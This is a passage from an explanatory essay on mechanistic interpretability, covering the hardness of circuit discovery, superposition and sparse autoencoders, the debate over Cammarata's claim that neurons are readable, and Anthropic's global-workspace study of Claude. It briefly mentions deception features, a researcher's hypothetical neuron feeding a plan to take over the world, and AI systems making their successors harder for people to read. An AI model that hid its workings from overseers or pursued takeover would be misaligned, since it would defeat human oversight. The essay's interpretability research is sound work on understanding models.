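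Some less ambitious searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. To find one, a program could delete neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 tests. The restored neuron is necessary to the remaining circuit, but many of the others may do nothing.

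A well-known 2023 method for discovering circuits automatically works roughly by removing components one at a time, as long as the model's behaviour does not change much. Adolfi and colleagues think this procedure helps explain why researchers' circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

These are worst-case results, so they show only that no fast method works on every network. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a similar theorem about training. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden neurons and one output neuron can classify a given set of examples perfectly. Developers can still train networks with billions of weights because the cases they meet are not the worst ones and they don't need perfect answers.

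Circuit discovery might turn out the same way. Trained networks could have regular structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also point out that programmers have good software for satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, and could translate the search for a circuit on one input into a satisfiability problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks automated circuit discovery methods with provable guarantees.

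The theorems also concern subsets of neurons, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features in a substitute network and did not try to find the smallest circuit. The theorems therefore give good reason to distrust any claim to have a fast, general method for finding the smallest circuits, but they do not rule out finding useful explanations.

### One network with several explanations

A search for an explanation might also find too many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues examined toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

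A logic gate shows how this can happen. An exclusive-or gate takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Method A checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. It outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Method B checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either answer is yes. The table gives the intermediate results, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

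| a | b | Method A: at least one | Method A: both | Method B: only a | Method B: only b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now imagine a network with four hidden neurons, one for each of the middle columns. Its output neuron computes

(at least one) − (both) + (only a) + (only b)

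and produces 1 if the total is above 0.5. This network gives the right output in all four cases. If a researcher deletes the two neurons of Method B, it still does, so she concludes that the network uses Method A. A colleague who deletes the neurons of Method A will conclude with equal confidence that it uses Method B. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help them, because both circuits have two neurons. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments too, many incompatible circuits remained after the researchers had kept only those that matched the network's behaviour and had no parts to spare.

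More interventions can resolve the disagreement in this example. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and someone forces the "both" neuron to 1. Method A alone would output 0, since 1 − 1 = 0, but the network still outputs 1 because "only b" is active. So Method A is not the full explanation. If someone instead forces "only b" to 0, Method B alone would output 0, but the network still outputs 1. The only explanation that fits both results is that the network uses the two methods together, as Claude did with its two routes to "Austin".

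*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the general point in terms of questions, such as what the network would output if someone changed a certain activation. An explanation e gives an answer to each question q, and its error is

L(e) = the average over q of D(the network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the questions have singled it out. When at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can eliminate some of its rivals but can never create new ones. Whether a network has a unique explanation therefore depends partly on what researchers ask about it.

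That makes non-uniqueness seem like a reason to think language models have not been explained yet, rather than that they never can be. However, if two routes through a network are exactly symmetrical, we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one. In a large network, backup routes may also operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

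The paper's title refers to a different problem, explanations of things that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the usual analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. In one demonstration, a probe used the activations of an untrained language model with random weights to predict, with some success, whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

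Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and discounting any result that also appears in the copies. If the trained network's result is stronger than those from all 20 random copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under 5%. Many published explanations might fail this test, but it takes little compute and works on large models.

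### A target that keeps moving

Someone could accept all these replies and still expect language models to remain opaque in practice. Each new model has new weights, so researchers must check whether the circuits they found in the previous one are still there. If it took three years to understand a model thoroughly and developers released a new one every year, a single team would have understood only three of nine models after nine years, and the other six would include the ones people were using.

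Model designs are also changing. Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought, but some newer ones, called latent reasoning models, carry their intermediate steps as activations and never turn them into words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers have proposed explanations of how these hidden steps lead to answers, but others then found that the steps often did not cause the answers. AI systems that help design their successors could also make them even harder for people to read.

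However, researchers don't have to start again with every model, because they can reuse the methods and software for tracing circuits even when the circuits differ. An old model's weights also don't change, so researchers can study them for as long as they want.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that today's networks could be much more intelligible than early ones. Xataka reports that he blames much of the difficulty of interpreting early networks on design flaws that kept the deeper layers from learning well, on imperfect tools, and on tests that a plausible but wrong explanation could pass. His experiments on vision and language models give the idea some support, but it remains a hypothesis.

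Unlike Bengio's doubt, the argument from pace would no longer hold if developers slowed down or the analysis became much faster. But an explanation that takes three years, even a complete one, can't help a company decide whether to release a model next month.

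## Whether the parts of a network have readable meanings

Explaining a network would take much less time if researchers could read its neurons directly. Most gave up on this because of neurons like 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The neuron fired strongly for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars, and nobody could see what the two had in common. In 2020, Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues presented it as a clear example of a polysemantic neuron.

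Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees it fire can't tell which of the four the network has detected. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained second networks to translate the activations into something more readable. In October 2026, Cammarata announced that he and his colleagues had misread the cat-and-car neuron, and that the translation may never have been necessary.

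### How five features can share two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a network has only two neurons and must record which of five features are present. The two activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a flat surface. Each feature has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next, and when a feature is present the network moves the point one unit in that direction. To read feature i, the network computes

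max(0, h · dᵢ − 0.31)

where h is the point and dᵢ is an arrow of length one in the feature's direction. The product h · dᵢ, called a projection, measures how far the point lies along the arrow. The bias of −0.31 and the cut-off at zero remove weak signals.

If only the feature at 0 degrees is present, its projection is 1, its two neighbours' projections are cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two are cos 144° = −0.81. After the bias and the cut-off, the first feature's output is 0.69 and the rest are zero, so the network has recovered the right feature while storing five in two neurons.

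The table shows what happens if the feature at 144 degrees is present as well.

| Direction of the feature | Reading when only 0° is present | Reading when 0° and 144° are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.69 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.31 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0 |
| 288° | 0 | 0 |

The network misses both features because each one partly cancels the other, leaving 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12. It also wrongly detects the feature at 72 degrees, because that direction picks up 0.31 from each of the two. Pairs of neighbouring features don't have this problem, so the network gets five of the ten possible pairs right and five wrong.

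The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the five is present one time in 100, independently of the others, two or more will coincide only about one time in 1,000. If each is present one time in five, two or more will coincide about one time in four. Consistent with this, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored only two of the five features when all were always active, but stored all five in this pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

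Both neurons in the pentagon are polysemantic. The first neuron is the horizontal coordinate, so it rises for the features at 0, 72 and 288 degrees and falls for the other two. These groupings depend only on how the features happened to be placed around the circle. If language models work this way, a list of what one neuron responds to is almost no help in understanding how the network organises its knowledge.

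But a polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, whose directions are at 45 and 135 degrees. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

If features are directions, researchers can look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite a network's activations x as a sum of entries from a dictionary:

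x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. The dictionary has many more entries than the network has neurons. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second, the sparsity penalty, raises the loss when many features are used at once. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy the autoencoder trades for a shorter description.

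In the pentagon, the point one unit along the 72-degree direction can be described exactly in at least two ways, as the 72-degree feature at strength 1 or as the features at 0 and 144 degrees at strength 1.62 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first.

The same preference can produce a false description when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both present. The point then lies 0.62 units along the 72-degree direction. The penalty is 2 for the true description and 0.62 for the false one, so the autoencoder activates the 72-degree feature even though it isn't present. Researchers who use this method have assumed that such coincidences are rare.

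Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract over 4,000 features from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and many were far easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held that feature at a high value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Other features corresponded to flattery, deception and errors in code. The researchers warned that finding a feature for deception does not show that a model is deceiving anyone, since a model needs a concept of deception even to read a detective story.

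Much of the model remained unexplained. The reconstructions may have missed as much as 35% of the variance in the activations. The largest dictionary had room for 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm then faded. Different teams that analysed the same model found different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. The piece is a commentator's summary of many studies. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions show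 that features from a related method can identify real steps in a computation, but readable features may not be the units the network itself uses.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A more direct check is to train sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which can't contain learned concepts because they haven't been trained. Researchers who tried this found that the autoencoders still produced plausible-looking features, and that the usual summary scores were often too similar to distinguish these features from those of trained networks.

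One possible reason is that the structure comes from the text. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and Korean words tend to occur near other Korean words. An autoencoder could therefore find a "Korean" feature in a network that has learned nothing about Korean. The researchers suggest that text may already contain many sparse features in superposition, and that random layers largely preserve them.

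*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing any result with the same analysis of randomised copies of the network, a test that suits autoencoders well. Suppose people can predict when a feature will fire 80% of the time in the trained network and 76% of the time in the copies. Only the four-point difference is evidence of something the network learned. Some features pass this kind of test, and the researchers who studied random networks say that some clearly reflect learned computation. Their finding counts against using average readability scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found such features.

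### The cat-and-car neuron, reinterpreted

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too soon. He had seen the images that activate neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might share, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

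In another famous example from the 2020 paper, InceptionV1 seemed to store information about cars in a group of "dog neurons". In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the journalist 高 (2026) reports that Cammarata's team cut connections in the circuit and concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and are left-right symmetrical. Later layers send the signal on to separate circuits for dogs and cars. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because researchers were generating images to activate them as strongly as possible, and the training photographs contained so many dogs that this process usually produced an image of a dog.

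Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one property and gradually extends to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic. Recursive generalization differs from superposition, which would put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

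DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) compares the image network InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a newer one of similar size that Cammarata trained on the same data. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, while about 99% of those in ConvNeXt's last layer had fairly clear functions. Cammarata thinks InceptionV1's result is partly due to the design flaws of early networks.

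To test the two explanations, he shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Superposition seems to predict that each of the ten neurons would hold a mix of unrelated features. Instead they became more general, and one merged ten detectors for curves at different angles into a detector for curves and rings. This is good evidence that a crowded network can generalise, but the pentagon suggests caution, because superposition works only for sparse features and curves are common in photographs. A network that would never pack curves together might still pack together a thousand facts that each come up once in a million sentences.

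### Could a clever observer explain anything?

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, among other things, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that a network may organise the world differently from us. It also shows how easily someone could invent a theme for a random list, since we can find a connection between almost any two things if we look for long enough.

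The way to guard against this is to make predictions about inputs nobody has looked at. In one of Cammarata's stranger cases, a neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the addresses contained "pr" words when he decoded them, and the Bengali contained "pr" too when translated, according to the essay's text as quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*. This case is more convincing than the V shape because the link could be checked.

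His team also ran a larger blind test, which DeepTech深科技 describes. For each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, one AI agent studied the neuron and wrote a description. A second agent, which could not see the neuron's weights or activations, used the description to write new text that should make the neuron fire and similar text that should not. Among the cases the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to make the neuron fire did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. Some of the new texts activated their neurons more than anything in a collection of over ten billion tokens.

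Because this test could have failed, it is much better evidence than a persuasive gallery of pictures. However, it cannot show that a description is complete. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to French cooking and to tax law, and the description mentions only the cooking. New French recipes would activate the neuron, texts about gardening would not, and the description would get a perfect score. To catch the omission, researchers would have to take a random sample of the neuron's real activations and count how many the description predicted.

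### What 1.7% and 90% measure

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Cammarata started the project, which could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons by its most generous measure. He now estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, that around 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, some with a trillion parameters or more.

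As thezvi points out, the interpretability figures of 1.7% and 90%, from three years apart, are not directly comparable, so they don't show that interpretability improved by that much. A third figure helps to separate the causes of the difference. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

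| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What he or his colleagues examined | 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| What counted as success | A short explanation captured over half the variance in activation | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

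The rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard, because the first two columns concern the same network and the difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of neurons. With a random sample of 500, the margin of error is only about four percentage points. Nobody has worked out how much the tools and the standard each contributed.

The standard alone could make a large difference. A neuron's main function might account for 40% of the variance in its activation, related functions for 20%, and weak, irregular firing for the rest. An explanation that described the main function perfectly would fail the 2023 test, even though the neuron clearly has one main function. Evidence from 2022 also suggests that the measure matters. People who looked quickly at neurons in small language models formed a clear hypothesis about 35% of them, about twenty times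 OpenAI's rate for GPT-2 XL a year later.

Counting poles rather than neurons raises the figure further for some neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons hardly go below zero, but many newer models multiply two weighted sums together to get each activation, so a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If a neuron is positive for rivers and negative for invoices, it has two unrelated jobs but counts as two poles with one job each. Counting this way is reasonable because the network can easily handle positive and negative activations differently, but 90% of poles having one job is a weaker result than 90% of neurons having one.

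### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture".

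The number of meanings a neuron has may depend on what counts as one meaning, just as the number of meanings of the word "run" depends on the dictionary. *NeuronScope*, a method from January 2026, breaks a description of a neuron into small testable conditions, then groups them by similarity of meaning. It might divide one neuron into a cluster for causes and another for prepositions, and treat each as a separate thing to explain. Under Cammarata's standard, the same neuron could have one job with two offshoots, since English often uses prepositions to express causes.

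Nanda also worries that researchers may be able to explain some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. In Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Nobody would find this by looking at pointed objects. A description of a neuron on its own can't rule out unusual uses of it in combination with others.

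Chris Potts of Stanford University went further, saying the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Calling the essay a hunch seems too harsh given the blind test on 200 neurons, but it is fair criticism of the claim that superposition plays almost no part in any network. Researchers who searched language models in 2023 found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition.

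*Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. The exact number means little because there is no agreed way to measure this. Hilton's estimate concerns how neurons work together, so it does not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, which concerns what neurons usually do. For example, knowing what some of the neurons do in the center's unexplained 432-weight network was not enough to explain how the network works.

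Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on the thresholds he chose. He calls it highly speculative that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs. He also thinks that whether a neuron has one meaning is "almost the wrong question", and would rather ask what the neuron lets through and keeps out.

### What later studies found

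A promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It reports that neurons are sparse, possible to describe concisely, and predictable. The team compared neurons with random directions, a control missing from much of the earlier work on autoencoders. They also tested descriptions by using them to simulate activations and to write new inputs. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Someone who checked only the common inputs would have missed the second mode, much as Nanda feared.

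Cammarata co-wrote the paper with other Goodfire employees, so it is not an independent replication. Evidence from other researchers supports parts of the argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits without training a second network. Sparsity was one of the main reasons for using autoencoders.

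Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce "John" when the model names either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although it seems to mix unrelated subjects if we look only at what makes it fire.

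Shone and Dunlap tested their account by switching neurons off. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata's view that researchers were partly looking at the wrong end of the neuron. But the figure only covers single occasions, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is still readable, though no single neuron contains it.

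In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

In the technical paper, Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model they tested raised its loss by just 2.9%. The closest thing to an outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), is less encouraging. It measured how many neurons 23 other open models needed for each token, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold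 because larger models have so many more neurons.

This study measured how many neurons matter and did not test whether anyone can interpret them, so it does not refute the claim about meanings. It does affect how much work an explanation would take. If each layer uses 320 neurons for a token and 3% of them are not understood, in line with the Qwen audit, then about ten neurons per layer are unexplained, and an error in one layer can affect all later layers.

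### Results that would decide the matter

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different results when someone trains the same network again from a new random starting point. If cats and cars share a neuron because both have a V shape, they should often share one again. If they share it only because the network had too few neurons, the second network should pair cats with something else. Researchers could test this on a few hundred neurons, choosing the groups before the second training run so that nobody could invent a theme afterwards. The test would need to include rare features, since superposition can store those with little interference.

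Researchers could test whether the descriptions capture what matters by replacing a layer's activations with values that another AI system predicts from the descriptions alone, much as Nanda, Chan and colleagues replaced neurons with a formula in their modular-addition network. Suppose a language model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 3.0 when the layer is switched off. If the descriptions bring the loss back down to 2.1, and descriptions of random directions do much worse, then people can read most of what the layer contributes. If the loss stays at 2.8, the descriptions leave out most of what the layer does, even if 90% of its neurons appear to have one job.

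## Whether the internals match a theory of human cognition

Knowing what each neuron does does not explain how thousands of them work together. A theory of cognition might help by giving researchers an overall organisation to look for. The most direct attempt so far uses global workspace theory, which tries to explain why people are conscious of only a small part of what their brains do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models contain a small set of representations that behave in several ways like conscious thoughts.

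### What the theory requires

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as ones for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. People are unaware of most of this work. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store, the global workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. Someone who notices the smell of smoke can mention it, remember that the oven is on and decide to go and look, even though speech, memory and planning depend on different processors.

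The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory about neurons, in which cells with long fibres carry the broadcast across the brain. They expect brain recordings to show "ignition", meaning that about a quarter of a second after someone sees or hears something, the activity either spreads suddenly and sustains itself or quickly dies away. They also expect the workspace to hold very little at once, which would explain why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

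"Conscious" here refers to what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech, which he distinguished from subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. They looked in Claude for five properties that accessible information has in people. People can report it, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it step by step and use it for many tasks, while routine processing goes on without it.

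### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that the search began with reportability. The team wanted to find representations of anything Claude could talk about if someone asked, even if it was not about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer. For the vector h at each position, calculate how a tiny change in h would change the last layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
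2. Average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts to get a single table, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply J by W, the table that the model itself uses to turn its last vector into a score for every token. This gives one direction in the chosen layer for each token. On average, strengthening that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later.
4. To read a particular activation h, compute softmax(W · norm(J · h)) and list the tokens with the highest values. Here "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities, as at the end of an ordinary run.

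Averaging across the texts separates what a representation stands for from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of four texts, but raises the score of "Paris" by 2 only in the one that asks for a capital. The averages are 1 for "France" and 0.5 for "Paris", so the direction is taken to represent mainly "France".

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that the middle layers represent things the same way the last one does. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" before that.

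Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It carried meaningful content only in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

In the main intervention, the team measures how strongly an activation points along two of the directions, such as those for "soccer" and "rugby", and swaps the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

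### Five tests

To test verbal report, the team asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the team swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. This is not very surprising, since the team had chosen these directions for their influence on what the model says. Claude also has other information about rugby, and changing that might have worked just as well.

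To check, the team measured each concept without the lens by averaging activations from requests such as "Tell me about rugby". They then split the result into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part contained 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the rest.

To test deliberate control, researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence normally, but the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling Claude to ignore a concept also made it appear, though less often, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. However, merely mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect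 as telling Claude to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may just be a response to reading the word, though this can't explain "seven", which was not in the prompt.

One prompt testing silent reasoning was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, swaps like this changed the answer to match the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

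The direction for "spider" might have contained a trace of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. But swaps of the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that Claude used the step before it had the answer. The team also repeated the experiment with separately measured concepts, as it had in the experiment on report. The table gives both sets of results.

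| What the team swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: top answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of a separately measured concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row, which is the most informative, shows that changing the rest of the concept sometimes worked, but almost only when the change could spread into the J-space in later layers.

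To test flexible use, the team replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. This shows that one representation can serve many tasks, but a success rate of about half at best doesn't show that it usually does. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the lens's directions.

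The final test concerned routine processing. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so seeing a word there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

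Line lengths gave a similar result. Claude could continue fixed-width text and break the lines in about the right place without any numbers appearing in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

### What Claude loses without the J-space

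The team then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers, but left in any tokens that Claude was likely to say next. When they did this over the widest range, Claude's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. It still judged sentiment and grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations, sonnets, analogies and decoding of shift ciphers were much worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it did not have to hold the intermediate results internally.

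The abilities Claude kept and lost don't divide as neatly as the theory implies. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space, yet Claude also did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. They suggest possibly defining automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. The results for Spanish and line lengths avoid this problem because the network was trained mostly to continue text, which gives us an independent reason to call that task automatic.

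### What the neuroscientists find missing

Anthropic invited the theory's developers to respond. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. On their theory, a machine is conscious if it can make information globally available and monitor itself. They think the J-space clearly provides global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring, such as the word "damn" appearing there when Claude fails to suppress a thought.

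Their first draft objected that nobody had shown ignition. They proposed presenting Claude with stimuli of gradually increasing strength and looking for a sudden switch. Anthropic's team then ran a related experiment with sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", in which they filled the gap with a blend of two countries:

(1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

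In the early layers, raising α from 0 to 1 moved the activation gradually from B to A. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry content, the activation stayed near one country until α reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. This looks like ignition, but the whole activation jumped, and the J-space became sharp only somewhat sooner. The jump could therefore be a general property of the middle layers, not specific to a workspace.

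Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active directions was a lot compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. They suspected that many of the directions were aspects of a single idea, and a later experiment supported this. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared after Claude had read the first few, apparently because the J-space was representing the category and not the individual words.

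Other differences are harder to remove with a new experiment. The theory predicts special neurons for the workspace, but the J-space uses the same neurons as everything else. Brains sustain a thought with loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that many layers may partly substitute for a loop, and that a model also forms a loop when it reads its own output. They add that Claude has no body, and that it has no memory of past episodes because conversations do not change its weights.

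They also suggested tests that psychologists use on people, and Anthropic adapted one. Claude reads about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then has to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. In people, deliberately overriding an automatic response like this is a standard sign of conscious control. This result supports the comparison more than another example of a readable thought would, because the test came from human psychology and the effect was so specific.

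### A set of representations or a workspace?

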